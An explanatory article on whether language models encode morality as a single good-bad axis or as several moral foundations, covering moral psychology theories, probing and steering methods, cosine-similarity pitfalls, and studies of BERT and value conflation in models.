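# Do Language Models Represent Morality as One Good–Bad Axis or as Several Moral Foundations?

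## Two accounts of morality, and how a model can hold a concept as a direction

Moral psychology is the study of how people judge acts right or wrong. In one of its oldest disputes, monists think that every moral judgment rests on a single concern, usually justice or harm, while pluralists think that there are several concerns, which cultures and individuals weigh differently. Researchers now ask a version of the same question about large language models, the programs that learn to produce text by predicting it. When a model processes a sentence about a theft or a betrayal, do the numbers inside it vary along one moral dimension or several?

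### Moral Foundations Theory

The best-known pluralist account is Moral Foundations Theory. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph laid out its list of concerns in 2004, after searching the work of anthropologists, psychologists and primatologists for concerns that appear in moral codes around the world and that evolution could plausibly explain. In *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013), Graham, Haidt and colleagues compare these concerns to taste receptors. Very different cuisines all have to appeal to the same five kinds of receptor, and moral codes likewise draw on a small stock of innate sensitivities, which upbringing develops or neglects. A girl in a traditional Hindu household and a girl in a secular American one start out equally ready to notice rank, but only the Hindu girl, who bows to elders from early childhood, gets much practice in showing deference.

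Haidt and Joseph named five foundations. Most of the violations in this table come from scenarios that psychologists have used in their studies.

| Foundation | Problem it helped our ancestors solve | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting vulnerable children | An adult sticks a pin into a child's hand |
| Fairness | Profiting from partnerships without falling prey to cheats | An employer secretly pledges to hire only people of one race |
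| Loyalty | Forming coalitions that hold together | A citizen burns the national flag in private |
| Authority | Getting on with those above and below in a hierarchy | A teenager openly defies a parent |
| Sanctity (or purity) | Avoiding infectious disease | A performance artist rolls around in urine |

In 2012, Haidt suggested a sixth foundation, liberty, which oppression violates. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a feeling against domination that often conflicts with respect for authority. For example, a gang leader who bullies a neighbourhood into obedience would violate it.

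The theory's proponents sort the foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are "individualizing" because they protect individuals from injury and unjust treatment. Liberty fits in this group too. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups and institutions together.

Moral foundations theory holds that there is more than one foundation, but not that there are exactly five. Graham and colleagues expected their own list to change within a few years, and they allow that there may be dozens of foundations, "but certainly more than one." They write that the theory would have to be abandoned if psychologists disproved that last claim.

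### Dyadic morality

In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray (2018) argue that moral judgment is based on perceived harm. By harm they mean an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient. These two minds, one acting and one suffering, make up the "dyad" of the title. An earthquake has no agent, so the damage it does is not harm in this sense. Observers perceive harm quickly and by degrees, and their perception can differ from the facts. The more clearly they see an agent, a victim and a causal link between them, the more wrong the act should seem.

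Schein and Gray think that a moral judgment needs a broken norm and a bad feeling as well as harm. Their test case is a diner who spits in his own soup before eating it. He breaks a norm and disgusts the other guests, yet few people would think him immoral. Schein and Gray attribute this to the lack of a victim. In experiments from Gray's laboratory, participants under time pressure read sentences with a nonsense verb. They condemned John more for "gishing" Mary if she cried than if she laughed, and more if he gished her on purpose than by accident. Since the verb means nothing, only the signs of harm could have affected their judgments.

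Schein and Gray still treat loyalty, authority and sanctity as categories of value, comparable to genres of music, and predict that people moralize a value to the extent that they see harm in violating it. In one of their studies, conservatives rated disloyal acts as both more wrong and more harmful than liberals did. More recently, Jake Womick, Emily Kubin and Gray traced many political quarrels to differing views of who is vulnerable, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026). They group possible victims into four clusters: the environment, the "othered", the powerful and the divine.

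### The quarrel over harmless wrongs

The two accounts disagree about acts that seem to hurt nobody. In an unpublished study from 2000 that psychologists have cited hundreds of times, Haidt and two colleagues described secret, loving, consensual sex between siblings and assured participants that no harm came of it. Participants condemned it anyway, even after they ran out of reasons, which Haidt calls "moral dumbfounding". Pluralists argue that if people still condemn an act when the story rules out harm, something else must be driving the condemnation, and sanctity is the obvious candidate. On this view, people cite harm afterwards to justify a judgment they have already made.

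Schein and Gray reply that participants still saw harm in the story, even though the researchers had written it out. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2015, participants did not believe that the siblings would suffer no bad consequences, and argument did not change their minds. In an earlier study in Philadelphia and Brazil, 59% of adults had named a victim of consensual incest. Schein and Gray point out that someone with a fear of flying would also fall silent if an interviewer forbade all mention of danger. They also have evidence that participants who had to answer quickly saw more harm in supposedly harmless acts than participants who had time to think. This counts against the view that people think of harm only after they have judged an act wrong.

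This is a good answer to dumbfounding, but it does not settle the larger argument. Schein and Gray also hold that judging an act wrong makes people see harm in it. When researchers told seven-year-olds that an arbitrary new act was "just wrong", the children came to associate it with harm. People may therefore perceive harm in an act because they have already judged it wrong for some other reason. In one study, the perceived harm of sanctity violations correlated at 0.70 with moral condemnation of them, but we would expect this whichever came first. The nonsense verbs do show that harm can cause condemnation, which pluralists accept while claiming that other things can cause it too.

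### What questionnaires show

Most of the human evidence on the structure of morality comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a 30-item survey in which people rate how relevant certain considerations are to their moral thinking and how much they agree with certain moral statements. Scores on the foundations rise and fall together. Schein and Gray cite correlations from a 2011 study by Graham and others: 0.88 between authority and loyalty, 0.80 between sanctity and authority, and 0.72 between care and fairness. A correlation of 0.88 means that two scores share about three quarters of their variation. Schein and Gray conclude that separate mechanisms are nearly impossible.

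The same 2011 study nevertheless found that a model with five factors fitted the answers better than a model with two factors or one. Studies elsewhere had the same result, including one in Sweden that Zangari and colleagues describe, though the fit was never very good. Results across countries are mixed. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable across WEIRD*, tested a short form of the questionnaire in 30 societies and found the five factors stable. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Another team used a short form in 27 countries and found that people's patterns of response differed too much to compare their scores meaningfully.

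These problems led Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, to write a new questionnaire. They split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (reward according to merit). Among 3,902 people in 19 nations, the two correlated only weakly, at 0.21 on average, ranging from roughly zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

The evidence for the two-group structure is weaker. In American data on the old questionnaire, care and fairness formed one cluster and the binding foundations another. With the new questionnaire, Atari and colleagues found a single cluster in 16 of the 19 nations. Only Ireland, New Zealand and Peru had two, and in Peru equality clustered with purity, which doesn't fit the two-group structure. The division into individualizing and binding foundations may hold only in some countries, so its absence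 from a language model would not by itself make the model unlike people.

All of these figures compare people with one another. We can learn from them that someone who cares a great deal about authority tends to care about loyalty too, but not whether a person judging a single act uses one process or five.

### Hidden states and directions

The easiest way to study a language model is to give it the same questionnaire that people answer. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) does this with GPT-3 and PaLM, asking each question 50 times and scoring the most common answer. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the internal representations of 14 models to test whether they represent the foundations separately or as one axis.

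A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists in turn, using the surrounding text. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state, or activation. Yu and colleagues read the hidden state of the last token because by then the model has processed the whole passage.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers. Imagine a model with only two, and suppose that it produces these hidden states for two sentences, each in a bad and a good version:

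| Sentence | Concern | Version | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana copied her neighbour's exam answers. | Fairness | Bad | (−2, 3) |
| Ana refused to copy her neighbour's exam answers. | Fairness | Good | (2, 3) |
| Tom kicked the injured dog. | Care | Bad | (−2, −3) |
| Tom bandaged the injured dog. | Care | Good | (2, −3) |

For both cheating and cruelty, moving from the bad version to the good one adds 4 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged. That step, (4, 0), is a direction, which is an arrow in the space of hidden states along which some property of the text varies. It is a good–bad direction because it leads from bad to good. The step from Tom's sentences to Ana's is (0, 6) for both the bad and the good versions. It is a foundation direction, which separates text about one moral concern from other text regardless of whether anyone behaved well.

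Researchers can find a direction by subtracting one group's average hidden state from another's, or they can train a linear probe. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. The weights give a direction. In the toy model, a probe with weights (1, 0) separates good from bad, and one with weights (0, 1) separates fairness from care. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, though the model may not use it.

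Steering tests whether the model uses a direction. The researcher adds some multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model is running and checks whether its answers change. For example, adding (4, 0) to the hidden state of the sentence about Ana's copying gives (2, 3), the hidden state of the sentence in which she refuses. If the model's verdict on her conduct changes from wrong to right, the direction has some influence on that verdict.

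### Two questions in one

"One axis or many?" combines two questions that have different answers in the toy model. Cheating and cruelty share one axis for how good or bad conduct is, while a second axis represents which concern is at stake. A different model might have no common scale of goodness, so that honesty raised one number and kindness raised another. Telling these models apart requires good and bad examples of each concern. If a researcher had only Tom's kick and a neutral sentence with the hidden state (0, 0), the difference between them would be (−2, −3). Calling that difference "the care direction" would be misleading, because it mixes badness with care.

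A single good–bad axis would be compatible with pluralism. Haidt defines a moral intuition as a sudden evaluative feeling, such as like–dislike or good–bad, and Graham and colleagues repeat this definition. Several foundations could all contribute to that one feeling, much as five kinds of taste receptor contribute to liking or disliking a meal. The axis would vindicate Schein and Gray only if perceived harm determined where a sentence falls on it.

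Separate foundation directions are equally ambiguous evidence. Yu and colleagues take the separability of the foundations inside models as support for pluralism over harm-based accounts. But Schein and Gray already accept the foundations as descriptive categories, and a model could distinguish a story about treason from one about incest while rating both as wrong because of the harm it associates with them. A foundation direction would count against the harm account only if it changed how wrong the model rates an act without changing how harmful the model rates it.

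## What correlations between moral directions can and cannot show

Much of the evidence about moral directions comes from computing one direction for each moral foundation and measuring the angles between them. The model seems to have a single moral axis if the directions for care and loyalty are nearly the same, and two if they are perpendicular. But the angles also depend on how researchers compute the directions and which sentences they use for comparison, so the same hidden states can yield evidence for one axis or for six.

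The usual measure of alignment is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The length of u, written |u|, is the square root of u · u. The cosine is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. It behaves much like a correlation coefficient.

### Two ways to compute a direction

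Let A be a set of texts about one foundation and B a set of comparison texts. The simplest direction is the difference of means, which Yu and colleagues use:

d = (mean hidden state of A) − (mean hidden state of B)

The other common method trains a linear probe to tell A from B and uses its weights, w, as the direction. A logistic probe, the most common kind, converts the score w · h + b for a hidden state h into a probability that the text belongs to A. Training adjusts w and the constant b to fit the probabilities to the labels. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trains one probe for each of six foundations and scales each w to length 1.

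Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, set out how the two methods are related. If the hidden states in A and B scatter around their means in the same bell-shaped pattern, the best possible probe has the direction

w = S⁻¹d

Here S is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the hidden state varies among texts of the same class and which numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, S⁻¹, shrinks the parts of d along which texts of the same class differ a lot. A gap between the means does little to distinguish the classes along those directions, because the classes overlap there.

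This can greatly change the cosine between two foundations' directions. Suppose that a hidden state has three numbers, for emotional charge, fairness and care. Text about fairness differs from neutral text by (2, 2, 0) on average, and text about care differs by (2, 0, 2), so the differences of means have a cosine of 0.5. Within both moral and neutral text, emotional charge has a variance of 4, the other two numbers have a variance of 1, and all three vary independently. Dividing each entry of the differences by its variance gives probe weights of (0.5, 2, 0) and (0.5, 0, 2), whose cosine is 0.06.

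Probes do not always give lower cosines. If emotional charge had a variance of 0.25, the probe weights would be (8, 2, 0) and (8, 0, 2), and their cosine would be 0.94. Probes make two directions look more separate only when the component the directions share is also the one that varies most within each class.

This seems to be common in practice. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of prompts that differed in one of six ways, such as whether the prompt promised to score the answer. The first principal component of the six differences of means, which is the single axis that explains the most variance among them, accounted for 68–97% of that variance. Li and colleagues attribute this to a common signal that the prompt has changed at all. Yet the cosines between probes for the same six contrasts averaged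 below 0.06 in absolute value. Moral foundations show a weaker version of this pattern. At the first layer of a small model, Reblitz-Richardson found a mean cosine of 0.41 with differences of means and 0.22 with probes.

Trained probes and differences of means often give very different directions for the same concept. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on truthfulness and sentiment, the directions at the probe end of the range had cosines of 0.25–0.46 with the difference of means. For 150 trained probes, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a median cosine of 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in another. A probe can put weight on some numbers just to cancel noise in others, so its weights need not point from one class towards the other.

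Which direction is better depends on whether it is used for detection or steering. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions from the adjusted probe to the plain difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was nearer the difference of means than the direction that detected best. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) computed directions from true and false statements about cities and added them to a 13-billion-parameter model's hidden states for false statements about Spanish words. The difference of means moved the model's answers 77% of the way to those it gave for true statements, while the logistic probe's direction moved them only 13% of the way, although both methods classified the statements about equally well. Low cosines between moral probes therefore show that a classifier can separate the foundations,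 but they are weaker evidence that the model relies on separate directions when it answers.

### Between one axis and six

Suppose that each of k foundation directions has length 1 and consists of a part that all of them share and a part of its own:

vᵢ = √c · s + √(1 − c) · uᵢ

Here s is the shared direction, and each uᵢ is perpendicular to s and to every other u. Only the shared parts contribute to the dot product of two moral directions, so the cosine of every pair is c. The fraction of each direction's squared length that lies along s is also c.

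How well would a single axis summarise the whole set? The best choice is the axis along the sum of the directions. That sum has a squared length of k + k(k − 1)c, because it contains k dot products of a direction with itself and k(k − 1) of one direction with another. Each direction has a dot product of 1 + (k − 1)c with the sum. Squaring this and dividing by the squared length of the sum gives the fraction of each direction that the axis captures:

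share of the first principal component = [1 + (k − 1)c] / k

This is the share without centring, meaning that the researcher has not first subtracted the average direction. The other k − 1 components split the rest equally. With six foundations, the results are as follows:

| Cosine of each pair, c | Angle | First component | Each of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.26 | 75° | 0.38 | 0.12 |
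| 0.5 | 60° | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |

A model's moral directions can fall anywhere between a single axis and six unrelated dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of about 0.26 for six moral probes. At 0.26, one axis captures 38% of the variance, more than twice what it would capture if the foundations were unrelated, but the other 62% lies elsewhere. Both "a shared moral axis" and "several distinct foundations" would be accurate descriptions of this result.

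The formula also means that the first component's share adds no evidence beyond the mean cosine. Reblitz-Richardson used the mean cosine to predict a share of 0.387 for the moral foundations and observed 0.388.

However, an average can hide groups. Suppose the foundations split perfectly into individualizing (care, fairness and liberty) and binding (loyalty, authority and sanctity), with a cosine of 0.65 between any two foundations in the same group and 0 between any two in different groups. Six of the 15 pairs lie within a group, so the mean cosine is 6 × 0.65 / 15 = 0.26. The first component holds 0.38 of the variance, the same as if all 15 cosines were 0.26. Only the second component differs, holding 0.38 of the variance with the split and 0.12 with equal cosines. To find out whether the foundations form groups, we need the cosine of every pair.

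### How the comparison text builds in the answer

Both methods pick up anything that distinguishes A from B, including things the researcher did not intend. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) give the example of a dataset in which the French text is disproportionately about men. A probe for French could then also learn to detect text about men. A probe for sanctity could similarly learn to detect mentions of food or bodies if the comparison sentences never mention them. Pairing each moral sentence with a neutral one of the same length, syntax and topic reduces this problem.

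The comparison text also affects the cosines directly, even between concepts that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that several concepts have mean hidden states m₁, m₂ and so on, and that the researcher subtracts the same baseline, b, from all of them. Let all these vectors be perpendicular and have the same length, L. The dot product of two of the resulting directions is

(m₁ − b) · (m₂ − b) = b · b = L²

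because every other term is zero. Each direction has a squared length of 2L², so their cosine is L² / 2L² = 0.5. The concepts are unrelated, but both directions point away from the same place. With a baseline twice as long as the concept vectors, the cosine would be 0.8.

Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated this effect with six concepts that have no obvious connection (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). The mean cosine was 0.53 when all six probes used the same 40 neutral statements as a baseline, and 0.013 when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences. We could therefore learn very little from a cosine of 0.5 between moral foundations if every foundation had the same baseline.

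Yu and colleagues use two comparisons, one of which is a social-norm baseline made up of breaches of convention that are not moral wrongs. Because all five foundations share this baseline, it tends to raise the cosines between them. But subtracting it also removes whatever conventional and moral breaches have in common. If the model represents bad manners as mildly bad, this removes part of the good–bad axis.

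They also compare each foundation with the other four. If the groups are the same size, the direction for care is its mean minus the average of the other four means. This equals 5/4 times the difference between care's mean and the average of all five. Differences from an average always add up to zero, so the five directions do too.

The five directions sum to zero, and if they have equal lengths, this alone determines their mean cosine. The squared length of the sum, which is also zero, equals the five squared lengths plus the 20 dot products between different directions. For directions of length 1, 5 + 20 × (mean cosine) = 0, so the mean cosine is −0.25. It would be −0.25 whether the model had five unrelated concepts of morality or five slight variations on a single one. If the lengths differ, the mean can move away from −0.25, but the cosines cannot all be positive.

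Any axis that all the foundations share also cancels out. Suppose every violation has the same large component of badness, s. The direction for care then contains s minus the average of four copies of s, which is zero even if the groups differ in size. A model with a very large good–bad axis would give exactly the same foundation directions as a model with none, if the foundations differed from one another in the same way in both models. These directions can show that a model distinguishes care from loyalty, but they cannot be evidence against a common moral axis.

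| Comparison for each foundation | Mean cosine if the concepts are unrelated and of equal length | A component common to all foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Its own matched neutral text | 0 | Remains |
| One baseline of the same length for all | 0.5 | Remains, unless the baseline has it too |
| The other four of five foundations | −0.25 | Cancels |

### The limits of counting dimensions

Some researchers count how many dimensions a set of directions occupies. Reblitz-Richardson counted the principal components needed to account for 90% of the variance among the six moral directions, and got five at every layer. This is weaker evidence for pluralism than it may sound, because five is the maximum. The calculation first subtracts the average of the six directions from each of them. The results add up to zero, so any five of them determine the sixth.

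Random directions also reach the maximum, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*), which is about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Reblitz-Richardson's main model. The count was already five before the model had any training, when its probes performed no better than chance.

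Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges the ceiling and concludes only that the foundations have not collapsed into one direction. The shared-part formula suggests that the number of dimensions does not support even this conclusion. Subtracting the average direction removes the shared part, however large it is, and leaves five components with 20% of the remaining variance each. Four of them account for 80%, so it takes all five to pass 90%. This would happen even if every pair of foundations had a cosine of 0.99, an angle of about 8°. The mean cosine is much better evidence against collapse than the number of dimensions.

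### Noisy estimates

Researchers estimate directions from a limited number of sentences, and errors in the estimates usually make the directions look less alike. Suppose that each estimated direction has a cosine of r with the direction that unlimited data would give, and that the errors for different foundations are independent. Errors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to one another and to the true directions, so

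measured cosine ≈ r² × true cosine

If r is 0.8, a true cosine of 0.40 shows up as about 0.26.

This is a realistic amount of noise. Each of Reblitz-Richardson's probes learns 2,049 parameters from 64 sentences. With so few sentences, many different sets of weights separate the two classes perfectly, so a probe's direction is uncertain even when its accuracy is perfect. To measure this uncertainty, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs 200 times, retrained the probes each time and compared each new direction with the original. In the middle and later layers of the main model, the average cosine was mostly between 0.80 and 0.85. This gives only a rough idea of r, because the original direction is also an estimate.

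Differences of means can be much more stable than probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained five versions of each probe on different portions of the data. The two least similar versions had a median cosine of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for differences of means. So probes tend to make concepts look separate both because they adjust for variation within classes and because they are noisy.

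Noise can occasionally make moral directions more alike rather than less. This happens when researchers use the same small set of neutral sentences as the baseline for every foundation, because any peculiarity of those sentences enters every direction. If each foundation has its own comparison sentences, a cosine well above zero is hard to explain as noise, but a low cosine could mean either that the foundations are distinct or that the researchers had too little data.

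### The choice of geometry

Even with unlimited data, the ordinary dot product may not be the right way to compare directions. A model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final hidden state with that word's vector. Park and colleagues point out that we could stretch or skew all the hidden states and apply the opposite transformation to the word vectors without changing any of the model's predictions. The cosines between directions would differ across these versions, but training does not single out one version as correct because it depends only on the predictions.

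For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. If we triple the first number in every hidden state, the directions become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8. But to keep a probe's scores the same, we must divide its first weight by three. Probe weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1) therefore become (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), and their cosine falls from 0 to −0.8.

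Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalise the point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Cosines stay the same if we rotate the whole space or scale it uniformly, but other linear transformations can change them. The exact number of independent directions stays the same under any invertible linear transformation, but it is less informative than the cosines because six random directions are almost certain to be independent. Yao and colleagues also distinguish a difference of means, which is a step through the space, from a set of probe weights, which is a rule for assigning scores. A cosine between the two only makes sense once the researcher has chosen a geometry.

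Park and colleagues propose a way to choose an inner product. Their "causal inner product" is a modified dot product that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. For example, a word's language can vary independently of the sex of the person it refers to ("king" and "queen", "roi" and "reine"). In practice, they compute it as uᵀC⁻¹v, where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This would be of limited use for moral foundations, since part of what we want to find out is whether care and loyalty vary independently.

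Golechha and colleagues also object that the modified product makes almost everything perpendicular. When they applied it to words for emotions, joy came out roughly perpendicular to sadness, where we would expect opposite directions. Random categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", looked just as well organised as real ones, and so did categories in a model with random, untrained word vectors. A method that makes opposites look unrelated would be a poor way to test whether morality has one axis.

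Ordinary cosines can still be useful. Park and colleagues' argument concerns the final hidden state and the word vectors, and they do not examine the intermediate layers where most moral directions come from. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* also argues that gradient descent, the procedure that trains these models, can make independent concepts almost perpendicular in ordinary geometry. A raw cosine of 0.26 means little by itself, but it is more informative if unrelated concepts, measured by the same method at the same layer, have cosines near zero. Even then, some of the difference could come from a larger scale along the axis that the moral concepts happen to share.

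### What each hypothesis predicts

Take the sentences about Ana's exam and Tom's dog again, but give each hidden state three numbers, for goodness, fairness and care. Copying is now (−2, 3, 0) and refusing to copy is (2, 3, 0). Kicking the dog is (−2, 0, 3) and bandaging it is (2, 0, 3). A neutral sentence is (0, 0, 0). By construction, this model has one good–bad axis and two separate moral concerns, but we can get three different cosines from it:

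- If we subtract the neutral sentence from each violation, we get (−2, 3, 0) and (−2, 0, 3), with a cosine of 0.31.
- If we average the good and bad versions before subtracting the neutral sentence, we get (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), with a cosine of 0.
- If we subtract the bad version from the good one, we get (4, 0, 0) for both fairness and care, with a cosine of 1.

Only the second calculation gives foundation directions that are free of good and bad. The third gives a good–bad direction for each foundation. The model contains both structures, but someone who saw only the second result might conclude that morality has several dimensions, or only one if they saw just the third.

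Three hypotheses make different predictions for these cosines:

| Hypothesis | Violations minus neutral text | Good and bad text together minus neutral text | Good minus bad text, within each foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moral axis and nothing else | Near 1 | No distinct foundation directions | Near 1 |
| One good–bad axis and several concerns | Between 0 and 1 | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| A separate scale of goodness for each concern | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

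Cosines between moral directions computed from violations alone are the easiest to obtain, because the standard vignettes describe wrongdoing, but they are the hardest to interpret. Any feature that the violations share raises the cosine. If all moral text had the same emotional charge, the cosine could be 0.31 even if the model had no common scale of goodness. Averaging good and bad examples would not remove the emotional charge, because acts of kindness have it as well as acts of cruelty. Subtracting bad text from good text does remove it, provided that the two are equally charged.

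Even if care and fairness share one good–bad direction, noise will keep the measured cosine between their directions below 1. If each measured direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, for example, the two measured directions will have a cosine of only about 0.64 with each other. A researcher can estimate this ceiling by dividing the sentences about care into two halves, computing a good–bad direction from each and measuring the cosine between the two directions. If the cosine between care and fairness is about as high as the cosine between the two halves of care, the comparison provides no evidence that care and fairness have separate scales of goodness.

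A different test is to train a probe to tell good conduct from bad in sentences about care and then use it on sentences about fairness. If the two concerns share a good–bad axis, the probe should rank honest conduct above cheating, and if each has its own scale, it should do no better than chance. Unlike a cosine, the probe's scores do not depend on the choice of geometry, because stretching the hidden states and adjusting the probe to match leaves the scores unchanged. The test can still mislead if good and bad sentences differ in some other respect, such as how often they contain "not".

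## Evidence for a single good–bad axis in embeddings and across different kinds of good

The first moral direction that researchers identified in a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, was a single axis from bad to good. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues found it in BERT, an early model that learns by filling in missing words (*Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, 2021; journal version 2022). They used a variant that turns a whole sentence into one vector, called a sentence embedding.

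### The moral direction in BERT

Schramowski and colleagues put 54 positive, neutral and negative verbs into ten question templates, such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", and averaged the ten question embeddings for each verb. They applied principal component analysis to the 54 averages. The first component ran from "kill", "murder" and "slaughter" at one end to "congratulate", "compliment" and "smile" at the other, and they named it the moral direction. The moral score of any new phrase is the dot product of its embedding with this direction, rescaled so that "kill people" scores −1.

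Twenty-nine students in Darmstadt and 234 people recruited online in ten countries answered yes-or-no questions about what one should do. To test BERT's scores, the proportion who answered yes was compared with them, and the correlation was 0.78 among the students and 0.79 in the online group. The scores partly reflected context. Killing people scored −1.0 but killing time scored 0.4, close to the human ratings. Some errors were large, such as a score of −0.6 for eating meat, which the online group rated at 0.8.

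The direction also distinguished acceptable from unacceptable actions in sentences unlike the ones used to find it. Schramowski and colleagues tested it on 966 pairs of similar sentences from a dataset of commonsense moral judgments. In one pair, someone fires a gun at a paper target in one sentence and at a person in the other. The acceptable sentence scored higher in 84% of pairs. This result would be hard to explain if BERT's embeddings had no general good–bad direction.

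### Why choosing the verbs matters

The first component depends on which items go into the analysis, so its dominance doesn't show that morality has one dimension in BERT. Schramowski and colleagues chose their verbs using an earlier method that had already ranked actions from things one should do to things one shouldn't, and they deliberately included both extremes.

Suppose that an embedding has ten independent numbers, one of which records goodness, and that each has a variance of 1 among ordinary verbs. Goodness then accounts for 10% of the variance and doesn't stand out. If a researcher instead picks very good and very bad verbs, so that the variance of goodness rises to 3, its share rises to 3/12, or 25%, and it becomes the first principal component even though the model hasn't changed.

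The first principal component explained 25.64% of the variance with the chosen verbs, but an average of 14.73% with randomly chosen ones. With random verbs, it correlated only moderately or not at all with the human scores. So ordinary verbs in BERT do not differ most in how right or wrong they are, although a researcher who looks for a good–bad direction can find one.

The human ratings can't show that there is only one dimension either. A yes-or-no answer to "Should I steal?" doesn't show whether the person considers theft unfair, harmful or disloyal. Any model needs an overall scale to predict such answers well, even if it also represents other moral distinctions.

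### Good deeds, good grammar and expensive watches

A good–bad axis, if one exists, may not be specific to morality. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether models confuse moral good with two other kinds of good, grammatical correctness and economic value.

They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. They made four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so that morality and grammar varied independently across the 68 sentences. A second set of 68 put objects of different prices into the same 17 scenes. For example, the kidney donor notices a nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

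Human ratings of morality and grammar in the first set had a correlation of only 0.05. Cho and colleagues asked more than 30 models for ratings from −10 to 10. In several, grammar ratings rose with moral ratings, with correlations of 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.33 in Gemma 2 9B. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence with an error about paying for clean water with "my retirement saving".

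The table shows a selection of models. The first column of figures is the correlation between a model's grammar ratings and people's moral ratings. The other two compare the model's economic ratings with its own moral ratings and with the logarithm of the objects' actual prices.

| Model | Grammar with human morality | Economic value with morality | Economic value with price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
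| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The last three models show essentially no conflation, and the same is true of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. There are exceptions to Cho and colleagues' description of the problem with grammar as one of open models. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS are open but largely avoid it, while the closed GPT-3.5 had one of the worst results, with a correlation of 0.56 between its grammar ratings and human moral ratings. The number of parameters made almost no difference, which Cho and colleagues take as evidence against the idea that models conflate kinds of value because they have too few dimensions to keep them apart.

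The results for Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 27B are hard to reconcile with a single all-purpose scale of goodness, which would be expected to affect ratings of both price and grammar. Qwen3 14B mixed morality with price but barely with grammar, and Gemma 3 27B did the reverse. The economic results may also partly reflect the wording of the task, which was to "rate the sentence" by the value of the "purchasable good" in it. A weaker model could easily confuse which good it was supposed to rate.

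The grammar results are harder to attribute to another cause. Cho and colleagues considered whether immoral and ungrammatical sentences might both get low ratings because they are unusual. To test this, they wrote new sentences with the same average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, at every level of grammar. Moral and grammar ratings still correlated at 0.40 in Qwen2.5 7B.

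Moral content affected the models' other ratings, but their moral ratings hardly changed with grammar or price. In most models, these moral ratings correlated with human ones at 0.97 or more. If models had a single undifferentiated scale, a badly written account of a kidney donation should have been rated less virtuous than a well-written one. Morality and grammar may still share an axis. These sentences range from mass murder to heroic rescue, so their moral content may move the hidden state much further along that axis than a few errors could. Alternatively, models may have a separate moral scale that interferes with other judgments.

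### The same conflation in hidden states and embeddings

Cho and colleagues also looked for the conflation inside several open models. They computed a morality direction as the difference of means between 48 good and 48 bad actions, and computed grammatical and economic directions the same way. They projected the 68 test sentences onto each direction. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions on the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75.

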